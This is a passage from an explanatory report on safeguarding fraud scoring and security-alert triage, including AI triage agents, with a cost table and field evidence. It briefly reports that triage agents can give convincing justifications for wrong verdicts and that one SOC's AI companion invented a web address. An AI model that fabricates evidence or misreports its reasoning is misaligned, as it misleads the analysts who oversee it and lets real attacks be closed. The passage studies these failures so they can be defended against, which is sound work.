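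Waiting 90 days before training on new labels makes a model slower to adapt to changes in customers' habits, so it flags honest payments for longer. The bank can use fraud reports immediately and delay only the "legitimate" labels, so that the model still learns quickly about new kinds of fraud. But the newest data will then contain too high a share of fraud, and the bank has to correct for this in training.

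Waiting helps a SOC less, because a wrongly closed alert may never lead to a complaint. A second review is more useful. If two analysts each mislabel 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both mislabel only 1%. If they tend to mislabel the same attacks, the figure could remain close to 10%. A SOC can save time by asking for a second review only when a new label would cause software to start closing a type of alert. Turcotte and colleagues propose weighting labels by analysts' experience and agreement, but they have not tested this.

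### Conditions for closing an alert with an agent

A triage agent can write a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict, so a SOC can require it to cite the records that support closing an alert, as AIDA does. AIDA keeps its search results in a log that its agents can add to but not change, so ordinary software can check that a cited record exists. This check would have caught the web address that the university SOC's companion invented, but it wouldn't show whether a real record is misleading.

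A search that fails or finds nothing should count as missing information, not as evidence that an alert is harmless. AIDA follows this rule, but missing records still contributed to missed attacks. Only ten of its 225 investigations of attack alerts included an empty search, but those ten accounted for four of its seven misses.

Escalating every alert for which an agent finds no records would be simpler but would raise many false alarms. In the five older approaches that Tsegai and colleagues tested, this rule would have raised between four and five false alarms for each attack alert it caught that the approach had missed. Attacks made up 18% of that sample. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack and the agents behaved the same way, the rule would raise nearly 1,000 false alarms for each missed attack alert it caught. An agent should therefore try other searches first and escalate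 only if the missing record could change the verdict.

Severe cases call for a person's approval. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully automatic, based on a task's complexity and risk. It illustrates the idea in a simulated SOC. Tsegai and colleagues also recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

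Existing products mostly reserve approval for steps such as cutting off a machine, even though delay is more harmful in those cases because an intruder can continue while the agent waits. Leaving a harmless alert open for another hour seldom hurts anyone, so requiring approval to close severe alerts mainly takes analysts' time. However, it protects only against mistakes on alerts that the system has correctly marked as severe.

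The person also has to judge the alert for themselves, and the trial of Microsoft's phishing agent suggests they are less likely to do so after seeing a "harmless" verdict. For severe alerts, a SOC may therefore want analysts to decide before they see the verdict, even though this saves less time.

### Comparing costs and field evidence

| Defence | Weakness it addresses | Main cost | Best evidence |
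|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Wrong closures that nobody sees | 500 analyst hours for 3,000 checks | Live use at Sophos |
| Planted attacks | Unknown miss rate for known attacks | Staff time, extra alerts, possible disruption | Laboratory replay |
| Adversarial training | Evasion through altered payments | 4–7% lower performance without an attack | Real payments, simulated attacks |
| Monotonic models | Evasion through added harmless features | About 20% lower F1 in MalSets | Live use at Microsoft |
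| Overriding rules | Low scores for very harmful events | More reviews or checks on harmless events | Legal limit on EU payments, effect not measured separately |
| Less feedback to outsiders | Attackers learning by trial and error | Poorer explanations for honest customers | Live use at Microsoft, effect not measured |
| Delayed or reviewed learning | Poisoning and honest labelling errors | Slower adaptation, second reviews | Reporting delays at Ant International, protection not tested |
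| Cited evidence and further searches | Agents closing alerts without support | About twice as many searches before closure | Laboratory benchmark |
| Human approval | Severe automated mistakes | Analyst time and sometimes delay | Simulation |

If hardening makes a model less accurate, a bank that keeps the same number of alerts will miss more ordinary fraud, and a bank that wants to catch as much ordinary fraud as before will have to stop more honest customers. The defence against poisoning that Paladini and colleagues tested also raised false positives. A bank may prefer to pay for audits, because the expense comes out of its own staff budget and does not fall on customers.

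Field evidence is scarce in this area. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 studies of alert screening by the quality of their evidence and found that only a small number had results from real operations. Of the defences here, audits (at Sophos and US Bank) and monotonic models (at Microsoft) have the strongest field evidence. None of these results separates deliberate attacks on the score from ordinary mistakes, so they show that the defences catch errors but not how well the defences stop an attacker who adapts to them.
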